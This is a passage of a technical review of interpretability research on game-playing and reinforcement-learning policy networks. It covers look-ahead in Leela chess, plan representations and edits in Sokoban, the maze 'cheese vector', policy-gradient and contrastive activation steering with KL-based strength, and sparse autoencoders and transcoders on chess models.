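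p.b. then tested a consequence of the disagreement in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. If Leela picks the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, its value head should give White a high chance of winning. The test used 1,895 composed chess problems with a single winning move, 1,274 of them forced mates in fewer than ten moves. Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half. But in the mates it solved, the predicted chance of winning was only about 40 percent, whatever the length of the mate, compared with about 30 percent in those it missed. It also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, the reverse of what one would expect from a player who calculates.

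Jenner replied that these problems may be too hard for Leela, which would then often find the first move by luck. The original study excluded such cases as far as possible by using only puzzles where the weak network did not find the move. When Jenner and colleagues repeated their edits on those puzzles and measured the value head's predicted chance of winning instead of the policy, they got similar results. So where Leela seems to look ahead, this affects both heads. p.b.'s results suggest that it looks ahead in only a limited set of positions, and Jenner considers it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

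Cruz's results support both planning and sophisticated pattern matching as explanations, and Cruz doesn't claim to be able to tell them apart. A head that does the same job for the third and fifth moves looks like part of a general method, while one that works mainly for mates, or for one arrangement of landing squares, suggests a collection of specialised patterns. Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann and colleagues found positions where the same network represents the right continuation but plays something else.

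To settle the question, one would have to know how Leela computes the third move, and nobody does. Researchers have got further with Sokoban.

### Reading and replacing plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Both groups studied versions of the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a policy network that gives a probability for moving in each of the four directions. It has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and runs through them three times before every move. Unlike Leela, it keeps activations from one move to the next, so a plan can persist while the player carries it out. Its training rewards it for solving levels and gives it no separate model of what each move will do.

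Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for two concepts on every square of the grid: the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each label is up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on the network's later moves, so the researchers let it finish the level and recorded what it did.

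The linear probes were trained on 3,000 games and tested on another 1,000. The smallest probe used only the 32 activations at the square whose plan it predicted. It did far better than the same kind of probe trained on the raw board, and adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped. The plan for a square is therefore mostly stored at that square, much as Leela stores a future move at the square where the piece will land.

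The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes change when the first attempt runs into an obstacle. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five turns, the predictions came to match the network's later moves more closely, as they should if the plan forms gradually.

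To test whether the network follows these plans, the researchers designed 200 levels in which the player had a short route and a long one, and 200 in which a box did. Without an edit, the network takes the short route. The researchers steered it with the probes' weights, which form one vector for each possible answer. They added the vector for "never" on squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers added vectors of similar length from probes with random weights.

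| Route edited | Layer | Trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Player's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Player's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors, used as a control, diverted the player in about 30 percent of cases, and the rate varied greatly from one random probe to another. Some arbitrary disturbances are evidently enough to make the network abandon the short route. The box edits at layer 3 are the most convincing because random vectors almost never sent the box the long way. After successful edits, the probes also decoded the new route from the network's activations, which suggests that the edits changed the plan and not just the next step.

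### Edits on difficult levels

These levels were simple and purpose-built. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested edits on hard levels from a standard collection. They say that a network represents a plan causally when a simple probe can read future actions from its activations and changing those activations changes the actions as the probe predicts.

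Their edit adjusts itself to the activations it finds. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the probe's vector for a direction, the probe's score for it is $\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{p}$, and the edit raises this score to a chosen level $\alpha$ with the smallest possible change:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - \mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{p})$$

For example, $\mathbf{h} = (3, 1)$ and $\mathbf{p} = (1, 2)$ give a score of 5. To reach a target of 15, the edit adds $\mathbf{p}$ twice, which produces $(5, 5)$. If the score is already above the target, the edit changes nothing. The researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero.

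The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4 percent. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. Editing with this probe changed the network's action as intended in 49.3 percent of about 24,000 cases. Many failures involved pushes that would have left a box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked.

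The probe for the player's direction was also fairly accurate, with an F1 of 72.3 percent, but edits made with it succeeded in only 7.1 percent of cases, or 20.7 percent with three attempts. Another probe predicted the next box the player would move with an F1 of 74.2 percent, and edits made with it succeeded in 5.5 percent of cases. A probe's accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of its causal effect, as it is for concept probes in general.

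The results for the player's direction look very different from those of Bush and colleagues, whose edits succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The two studies used different levels, and Bush and colleagues edited the activations at several squares along a route, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited only those at the current square. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the activations at the other squares still represented the old plan and contradicted the edit. When they stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan.

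### The plan in individual channels

A year later, the same group found that it could read the plan without probes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of their network by hand. They classified 59 as path channels, most of which represent movement in one direction. If a "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, the network will push a box to the right from that square. Some channels represent the next few moves and others later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

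Editing these channels directly worked better than editing along a probe's direction. The table gives the share of edits that made the network take a chosen alternative action.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Box direction, with a probe | 82.5% |
| Box direction, in channels | 86.3% |
| Player's direction, with a probe | 20.7% |
| Player's direction, in channels | 53.2% |
| Box and player's directions, in channels | 88.1% |
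| Next action, in channels | 98.9–99.7% |

The channels for the next action score highest but are the weakest evidence of planning, because they pass on a decision that the network has almost made. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes score lower because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, and changing those channels does nothing useful. The score for the player's-direction channels remains low because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

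The researchers used an ablation to test whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next. They set the stored values of a group of channels to zero, so that those channels held only what the network could recompute from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, and erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the share by 41.3 percent.

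Because individual channels represent the plan, the researchers could study the weights that build it. Some weights start short pieces of route next to boxes and targets. Others extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last steps so that an alternative can form. When a box has two possible routes, the direction with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes and set the weights that cause this suppression to zero. Both routes then stayed active.

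This is closer to search than anything shown in Leela. In 2024, the group found no sign that the network evaluates competing plans, but had little confidence in that result. The later study found a mechanism that selects between routes, though the activations do not measure a route's length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to its target sooner.

The Sokoban results also bear on the objection to the chess study. The weights that extend a route are the same at every square, so the network can assemble routes it has never seen from single steps, which a store of memorised routes could not do. Sokoban is a much easier case, though, with four possible moves and no opponent. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 grids, and long routes tended to fade on larger ones. To test their account further, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by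 1.4. This made longer routes stable, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level.

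## Constructing a steering direction and setting its strength

Activation patching needs a suitable second position for every edit, whereas researchers can compute a steering direction once and add it to the activations for other positions at any strength. The Sokoban studies took their directions from probe weights. Researchers can also get a direction by subtracting one set of activations from another, following the gradient of a reward or of a chess concept, or using a learned sparse feature. A direction from any of these sources may work only in some positions, and too high a strength can ruin the policy.

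### Channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. It takes an image of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: move up, down, left or right, or stay still.

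Other researchers had trained this network on mazes where the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right anyway. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at what they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. It did so less often when the cheese was far from the decision square or from the corner.

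About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels of 16 × 16, or 32,768 numbers. The researchers moved the cheese around, looked at each channel, and found 11 whose high values followed the cheese. In each of 200 mazes, they then replaced these channels' values with those from another maze and checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40 percent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's location, along with some other information about the maze.

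A second measure shows a smaller difference. Averaged over every square of a maze, the action probabilities changed by 1.26 percent when the cheese was at a random location and by 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. Most squares in a maze have only one sensible exit, so this average may hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a choice.

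### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

Channel 55, one of the 11, normally has values of about 0.6 at the cheese. Mini and colleagues chose a square in the maze, found the matching point in the channel's grid and set that single activation to +5.5. The mouse often went to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese. They chose 5.5 after trying a range of values on one maze.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated how likely the mouse was to walk straight there. If $p_i$ is the probability of the correct action at step $i$ of an $n$-step path, the score is the geometric mean:

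$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Taking the $n$th root keeps paths from scoring lower just because they are longer. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a value of +1.0 in each. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also represent where the cheese is.

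On a ten-step path with a score of 0.647, the mouse has only a 1.3 percent chance of walking to the target without a wrong step or pause, since $0.647^{10} \approx 0.013$. It may still get there less directly. These scores therefore do not measure how often the mouse reaches the target.

The edit works best for squares near the path from the bottom-left start to the top-right corner. Scores fall with distance from this path but stay above the unedited network's at every distance. When the researchers instead patched in channels from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right. Evidently, the edit often fails to override the network's existing tendency to head for that corner.

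### Subtracting the cheese

To set one activation by hand, researchers have to know which channel matters. Subtraction avoids this. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the mouse at the start, and took the difference over all 32,768 activations:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{cheese}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{with cheese}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{without cheese}}$$

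They then subtracted this cheese vector from the activations wherever the mouse went in that maze. At the starting square the result is trivial, because the subtraction just reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the activations are different, so the edit is not guaranteed to work. Yet across 100 mazes, it lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 81 to 3 percent.

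Adding the vector had no comparable effect. Mini and colleagues think this is because the vector represents the presence of cheese at one location, so subtracting it hides the cheese from the network, while adding it supplies information the network already has. If the vector represented a general attraction to cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more often. In their tests, a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original place, which supports their explanation. But the explanation is incomplete, because in a few mazes subtracting the vector and removing the cheese had different effects.

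The researchers built a second vector by changing a maze so that its open squares reached further into the top right corner, then subtracting the original maze's activations from the changed maze's. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Reversing a direction does not always reverse its effect. When the researchers subtracted the first vector and added the second at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

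### A network with several targets

A follow-up in 2026 used Heist, a game from the same collection, in which the player must collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, before reaching a gem. The network had five convolutional layers. The same channels responded to all four objects, at a different level for each, and no object had separate channels comparable to the cheese channels.

This suggested adding the same number to every activation in a layer. The test maze had no locks and one object in each of its four arms. Without an edit, the agent collected the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in a late convolutional layer made it take the green key first in 94 percent of cases, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52 percent. Edits to that layer sent it to the gem in at most 3 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for edits to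 the first layer. It was hard to predict which number would lead to which object.

Strongly negative activations mark the areas that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. Adding a constant therefore makes the activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone. This explains part of the effect, but the switch to the red key remains unexplained.

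In another test, the researchers set the activations in three of the arms to zero, and the agent always went to the fourth. Zero is within the normal range for these activations, so this result is better evidence of how the network works than an edit that needs extreme values. Most of the successful edits to a single point in a channel used values outside the normal range. The same concern applies to channel 55 in the cheese network, where +5.5 is about nine times the usual value.

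### Averaging over many examples

The cheese vector comes from a single pair of inputs, so it includes everything that differs between them, such as the cheese's exact location. Contrastive steering averages over many examples instead. Researchers collect one set of runs that show a property and one set that don't, and subtract the mean activations:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_+|}\sum_{\mathbf{h}\in\mathcal{D}_+}\mathbf{h} \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_-|}\sum_{\mathbf{h}\in\mathcal{D}_-}\mathbf{h}$$

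Suppose the first set contains the activations $(3, 1)$ and $(5, 1)$ and the second contains $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. The means are $(4, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction $(3, -1)$. Differences that occur equally often in both sets cancel out. For robot policies, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes a version in which the two sets come from successful and failed attempts at a task. This version scales the direction to length one so that the strength alone sets the size of the edit. In the example, $(3, -1)$ becomes $(0.95, -0.32)$.

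As in Sokoban, a probe can be accurate without giving an effective steering direction. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* took its directions from linear probes that predicted which goal an agent was pursuing in the survival game Craftax. The probes were accurate, but steering with them did not make the agent pursue other goals. Probes on the raw input were also accurate, so the original probes may only have detected which goal suited the situation.

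### Two futures from the same position

Contrastive steering has a more basic problem when the two sets differ in what the agent did rather than in what it saw. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) demonstrate this in *Policy Gradient Steering* with a small grid where an agent can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. The policy is a plain feed-forward network that takes only the current state as input. Suppose researchers want the agent to prefer the upper route, so they compare runs that took the upper route with runs that took the lower one.

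Both kinds of run start from the same square. The network's activations depend only on its input, so they are the same in both, and the difference is

$$\mathbf{h}^+ - \mathbf{h}^- = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{h} = \mathbf{0}$$

The program chooses between the routes afterwards, when it samples an action from the probabilities. Averaging over all the later squares as well gives a nonzero difference, because the runs then pass through different squares. But this difference describes where the agent went after choosing, so adding it at the fork may not change the choice.

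The argument doesn't apply to the cheese vector, since a maze with cheese and one without are different inputs. It applies whenever the input is the same and only the outcome differs, as when a chess network plays a fork in one game and misses it in another from the same position. The problem might not arise in a network with memory, like the one in the Sokoban studies, if its stored activations already differed before the choice.

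### Policy gradient steering

The alternative that Poupart and colleagues propose looks at the actions themselves. The gradient of an action's log probability is the direction in which to change the activations to make that action more likely as quickly as possible. Two actions have different gradients even when they start from identical activations. The method has four steps:

1. Let the unedited network act, and record each state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ it took.
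2. Score each action by the total reward $G_t$ that followed it, with an optional discount for later rewards.
3. At the chosen layer, compute the gradient of the action's log probability.
4. Multiply each gradient by its score, less a baseline $b$ such as the average score, and take the mean.

As a formula, this is

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathrm{mean}_t\left[(G_t - b)\,\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

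Researchers also use this kind of average to train policies by reinforcement learning, but there they differentiate with respect to the weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and the result is a single vector to add to the activations in every state.

The fork in the grid shows why this works. Suppose the two activations are simply the logits for going up and down, with probabilities of 43 and 57 percent. The gradient of log probability is $(0.57, -0.57)$ for going up and $(-0.43, 0.43)$ for going down. With one run of each kind, a reward of +1 for the upper route and −1 for the lower one, the average is

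$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.57, -0.57) - (-0.43, 0.43)\right] = (0.5, -0.5)$$

Adding this vector raises the logit for going up and lowers the other, whereas the contrastive difference at the same square is zero.

The table shows how often the agent took each route when the researchers steered towards it, using directions built from the network's own runs.

| Method | Upper route | Lower route |
|---|---|---|
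| No edit | 43% | 57% |
| Random direction | 45% | 57% |
| Contrastive steering | 41% | 52% |
| Policy gradient steering | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 86% | 92% |

Two more elaborate methods that also compare activations from the two kinds of run reached only 49 and 45 percent for the upper route. Policy gradient steering still reached 82 percent with one example run per route. In the main comparison it edited two layers and the contrastive methods edited one, but it still reached 81 percent in a separate test that edited only that one layer, so the extra layer doesn't account for the gap. The grid isolates a case where contrastive steering should fail, so its results are little guide to how the methods compare when the inputs differ.

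### Setting the strength from a permitted change

Researchers usually set the strength by trying several values and keeping the best. In *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot policy's success rate on one group of tasks rose from 82.8 percent without steering to 88.2 percent at a strength of 0.5, then fell to 73.2 percent at a strength of 2. On another group of tasks, the success rate was still rising at 2, so the best strength for one group can reduce success on another.

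Poupart and colleagues also describe a way to calculate the strength. They first decide how much the action probabilities may change, as measured by the KL divergence between the original policy and the edited one. For a small edit $\alpha\mathbf{v}$, this divergence is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, \mathbf{v}^{\top} F \mathbf{v}$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the average of $\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^{\top}$ over states and actions, weighting each action by its probability, where $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the action's log probability. The quantity $\mathbf{v}^{\top} F \mathbf{v}$ is the average of $(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{g})^2$, so it measures how sensitive the policy is to an edit along $\mathbf{v}$. The linear term in $\alpha$ vanishes because the divergence is zero at $\alpha = 0$ and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero.

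If $\varepsilon$ is the permitted change, solving for the strength gives

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\mathbf{v}^{\top} F \mathbf{v}}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\mathbf{v}^{\top} F \mathbf{v} = 0.5$, the strength is $\sqrt{0.2/0.5} \approx 0.63$. If the policy were four times as sensitive, the strength would be half that. In practice, the sensitivity can be estimated without computing the whole matrix $F$. For chess, Poupart and colleagues applied the direction at a strength of ±0.001, measured the divergence and calculated the sensitivity from it.

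### Why large strengths break the formula

A policy with two equally likely moves has a sensitivity of 0.5 if the edit adds a multiple of $(0.71, -0.71)$ to their logits. One can then compare the formula with the true divergence.

| Strength | Probability of first move | Predicted KL | True KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 71% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.26 | 86% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2.53 | 97% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
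| 6.32 | 99.99% | 10 | 3.8 |

The formula is accurate at low steering strengths but predicts too much change at higher ones. It treats the policy's sensitivity as constant, but once the first move has nearly all the probability, increasing the strength has less and less effect.

The formula can also underestimate the divergence. If the first move starts at 1 percent instead of 50, a small edit hardly changes the distribution. The sensitivity is only about 0.02, so the formula gives a strength of 3.2. That raises the move to 47 percent, with a true divergence of 0.59, almost six times the permitted amount. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out that the approximation can be larger or smaller than the true divergence.

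According to *FishBack* (2026), the leading error grows with the cube of the edit's size, and the approximation is reliable only within a certain radius. Doubling the strength multiplies the predicted divergence by four but this error by eight. Edits in the middle of a network add another source of error, because a large change can switch ReLUs on or off and alter how later layers respond.

In the grid, policy gradient steering produced a divergence of 0.097, close to the permitted 0.1. Directions from LoRA, a method that trains a compact change to the weights, averaged 0.138 and varied widely, because one had almost no effect at small strengths. The limit applies to the average change over states, so the policy may change much more in some positions than in others. Poupart and colleagues recommend reporting the measured divergence along with the intended one.

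### Forks, pins and skewers

Poupart and colleagues also tested their method on Maia-1500, one of the networks trained to predict human chess moves. They built separate directions for forks, pins and skewers, using 40 Lichess puzzles per tactic. A fork attacks two pieces at once. A pin holds a piece in place because moving it would expose a more valuable one behind it, and a skewer attacks two pieces in a line with the more valuable one in front. The reward was 1 for the puzzle's correct move and 0 for any other.

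Each direction has one number for each of 64 channels in each of the network's six blocks, and the edit adds that number at all 64 squares. Three directions therefore take 3 × 6 × 64 = 1,152 numbers, while fine-tuning the weights in the same blocks takes 663,552. The researchers allowed every method a divergence of 0.1 per tactic and measured the average rise in the log probability of the correct move on new puzzles.

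| Method | Stored numbers | Gain from one tactic's edit | Gain with all three | KL with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient steering | 1,152 | 0.403 | 0.804 | 0.689 |
| LoRA | 46,080 | 0.378 | 0.803 | 0.658 |
| Fine-tuning | 663,552 | 0.382 | 0.807 | 0.670 |

A gain of 0.403 multiplies the correct move's probability by about 1.5, for example from 20 to 30 percent. A gain of 0.804 would raise the same 20 percent to 45 percent. Policy gradient steering matched fine-tuning here while storing less than a five-hundredth as many numbers. It did about as well on Maia-1100 and Maia-1900, although no method came first on all three networks. These gains measure a preference for the correct move in puzzles, and Poupart and colleagues caution that they don't measure playing strength.

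The directions reinforced each other, since every tactic gained more from the combination than from its own direction. But the combined edit also changed the policy far more than any single one. The formula predicts a combined divergence of 0.3 if the three directions affect the policy in unrelated ways, and 0.9 if they are identical, because tripling the strength multiplies the divergence by nine. The measured 0.689 suggests that they overlap a good deal, perhaps because each makes the network favour forcing moves. Some of the extra gain may therefore come from stronger steering along what the directions share. Steering with a single direction at a divergence of 0.689 would help to show how much of the gain comes from strength alone.

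The layer mattered more than the amount of stored data. For a single tactic, editing only the first block produced a gain of 0.417, compared with 0.152 for the last block and 0.093 for the policy head. Storing separate values for each square increased the total to 73,728 numbers and halved the gain to 0.208. Forks can occur anywhere on the board, so 40 puzzles may be too few to learn a separate value for every square.

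### Random directions as a control

Any large enough edit can change a policy, even if its direction is meaningless, as random vectors did in the Sokoban experiments. Adding a random vector of the same length as the real one shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the edit alone. The chess experiment with Maia-1500 did not include this control.

Vectors of equal length can disturb a policy by different amounts, because a policy is more sensitive in some directions than in others. A random vector may do nothing because it has no effect on later layers. It may also do too much, as when random numbers of about the same size as those in the cheese vector made the maze network's policy incoherent. A stricter control matches the random and steering edits by their KL divergence from the unedited policy. Poupart and colleagues did this when steering a team towards passing in a simulated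 football game. The team completed 6.0 passes per match without an edit, 5.6 with a random direction (divergence 0.11) and 29.8 with policy gradient steering (divergence 0.12). The numbers varied a lot from match to match, but the random direction clearly did not reproduce the effect.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares contrastive steering directions in language models with three controls: random directions of equal length, directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that change the output on unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence. The real directions raised the measure of the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the effects of all three controls were near zero. The shuffled-label control is useful because it changes only the link between each example and the behaviour.

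Researchers need to compare a steering direction's effect with the range of effects from many random directions. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength. A different random direction might have had a larger effect or none.

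## Finding concepts without labels and tracing their effect on a move

A probe can only look for a concept that somebody has named. A strong network may also represent properties of a position that players have no name for, and these may matter more to its choice of move. In the chess transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied, probes for human concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85 percent accurate in early layers but only 50 to 65 percent accurate in deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold the same concepts in a form the probes couldn't read, or they may represent something else. To find out, researchers can use an algorithm to split the activations into recurring components, then work out what each one represents.

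### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has activations. In this account, each concept has its own direction, and the directions overlap, which causes little interference when few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover those directions. It learns to rebuild a set of activations from a few components out of a large collection. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, write the standard version as

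$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the original set of activations and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ the rebuilt one. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction of length one, called a sparse feature, and $\mathbf{f}$ lists how strongly each feature is active. Training looks for the weights that minimise

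$$\lVert\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. Suppose the feature directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activations are $(3, 4)$. The autoencoder could combine 3 of the first direction with 4 of the second, for a total strength of 7, or use 5 of the third alone. Both rebuild the activations exactly, so the second term favours the single feature because its total strength is lower.

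The penalty also pushes the strengths below the values that would rebuild the activations best. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing each strength $f_i$ in the penalty with $f_i^{\,p}$ and lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. With a small $p$, the penalty depends much more on how many features are active than on how strong they are.

### Scoring features against known boards

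Autoencoders are hard to evaluate on language models because nobody has a list of the features a good one should find. Board games provide a partial list, since anyone can check facts about the board, such as whether there is a knight on f3. Karvonen and colleagues used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Both models take only the moves as input. For each game, they trained more than 500 autoencoders on the model's activations after the sixth of its eight layers.

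They scored the features in two ways. For coverage, they took each of the 768 possible facts about which piece stands on which chess square, found the feature that best predicted it, and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find features that were at least 95 percent precise for some fact. On another 1,000 games, they assumed a fact was true whenever one of its features was active, and compared the resulting board with the real one.

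| Score | Autoencoder, random network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders reconstructed most of the board, even though few of their features matched a single fact about it. This can happen when a feature represents a common arrangement of pieces. When active, the feature reliably indicates every piece in the arrangement, but it misses those pieces in other arrangements, so it raises the reconstruction score more than the coverage score. Because the autoencoders scored lower than the probes, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders miss some of the information in the activations.

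Autoencoders with 8,192 features also scored higher than those with 4,096, although the two sizes did equally well on the usual measures of sparsity and how well the model predicted moves from the rebuilt activations. But the researchers chose the list of facts used for scoring, so finding a concept they didn't think of doesn't raise an autoencoder's score. The scores also don't show whether a feature is useful for edits. A later section compares autoencoders with probes for that purpose.

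### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how a layer computed them. A transcoder imitates the computation itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe it as a wider and sparser stand-in for a feed-forward step. It takes the same input $\mathbf{x}$ as that step and learns to predict its output. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the training loss as

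$$\lVert\hat{\mathbf{y}} - \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the predicted output and $\mathbf{z}$ contains the strengths of the features. Each feature has a direction $\mathbf{e}$ that it detects in the input and a direction $\mathbf{d}$ that it adds to the output. If feature $i$ comes before feature $j$ and nothing rescales the residual stream between them, feature $i$ directly contributes

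$$z_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)$$

to the input of feature $j$. The product in brackets depends only on the weights and is the same for every input, while $z_i$ depends on the position. This separation makes transcoders suitable for tracing a computation from feature to feature.

In a chess transformer, though, transcoders alone can't show how information about a bishop on d3 reaches h7, because attention carries it there.

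### Decomposing a whole chess network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, decomposed both steps in every layer of BT4, a Leela Chess Zero network with 15 layers and 1,024 activations per square. Their transcoders control sparsity directly, by keeping only the 30 strongest features on each square and setting the rest to zero:

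$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{Top}\text{-}30\,(W_E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_D\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_D$$

For attention they used a method called Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. It replaces a layer's 32 attention heads with thousands of much simpler ones, each of which moves a single number between squares. The activation of such a feature on square $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_j)$$

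where $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_j$ is the number the feature reads from square $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between the squares. The separate terms of the sum show which squares the activation came from. For the bishop, one can see how much of a feature's activation on h7 came from d3.

Each layer has 16,384 transcoder features and the same number of attention features, for a total of 491,520 in the network. Lin and colleagues trained the features on 800 million squares from Lichess games, equivalent to 12.5 million positions.

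### Checking features with chess rules

To interpret a feature, Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where it was most active, proposed a rule, and had a program test the rule. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of the squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active. They report 21 features, including these:

| Layer and type | Rule for the square | Precision | Recall |
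|---|---|---|---|
| 0, transcoder | An enemy knight stands here | 100% | 100% |
| 0, attention | An enemy rook defends it along a rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| 1, transcoder | The enemy queen threatens mate in one here | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| 6, transcoder | One's own pawn can capture a piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| 8, attention | One's own bishop can reach it | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| 14, transcoder | The most likely move starts here | 88.0% | 1.7% |
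| 14, transcoder | The most likely move ends here | 99.2% | 78.7% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall of some features to feature splitting, in which several narrow features divide what a person would consider one concept. If so, the features' names are too broad. The layer 1 feature marks only a tenth of the squares where the enemy queen threatens mate, and nothing in the rule distinguishes those squares from the rest. The activation threshold lowers precision. A feature counts as active once it exceeds 10 percent of its maximum, so weak responses on irrelevant squares count as errors.

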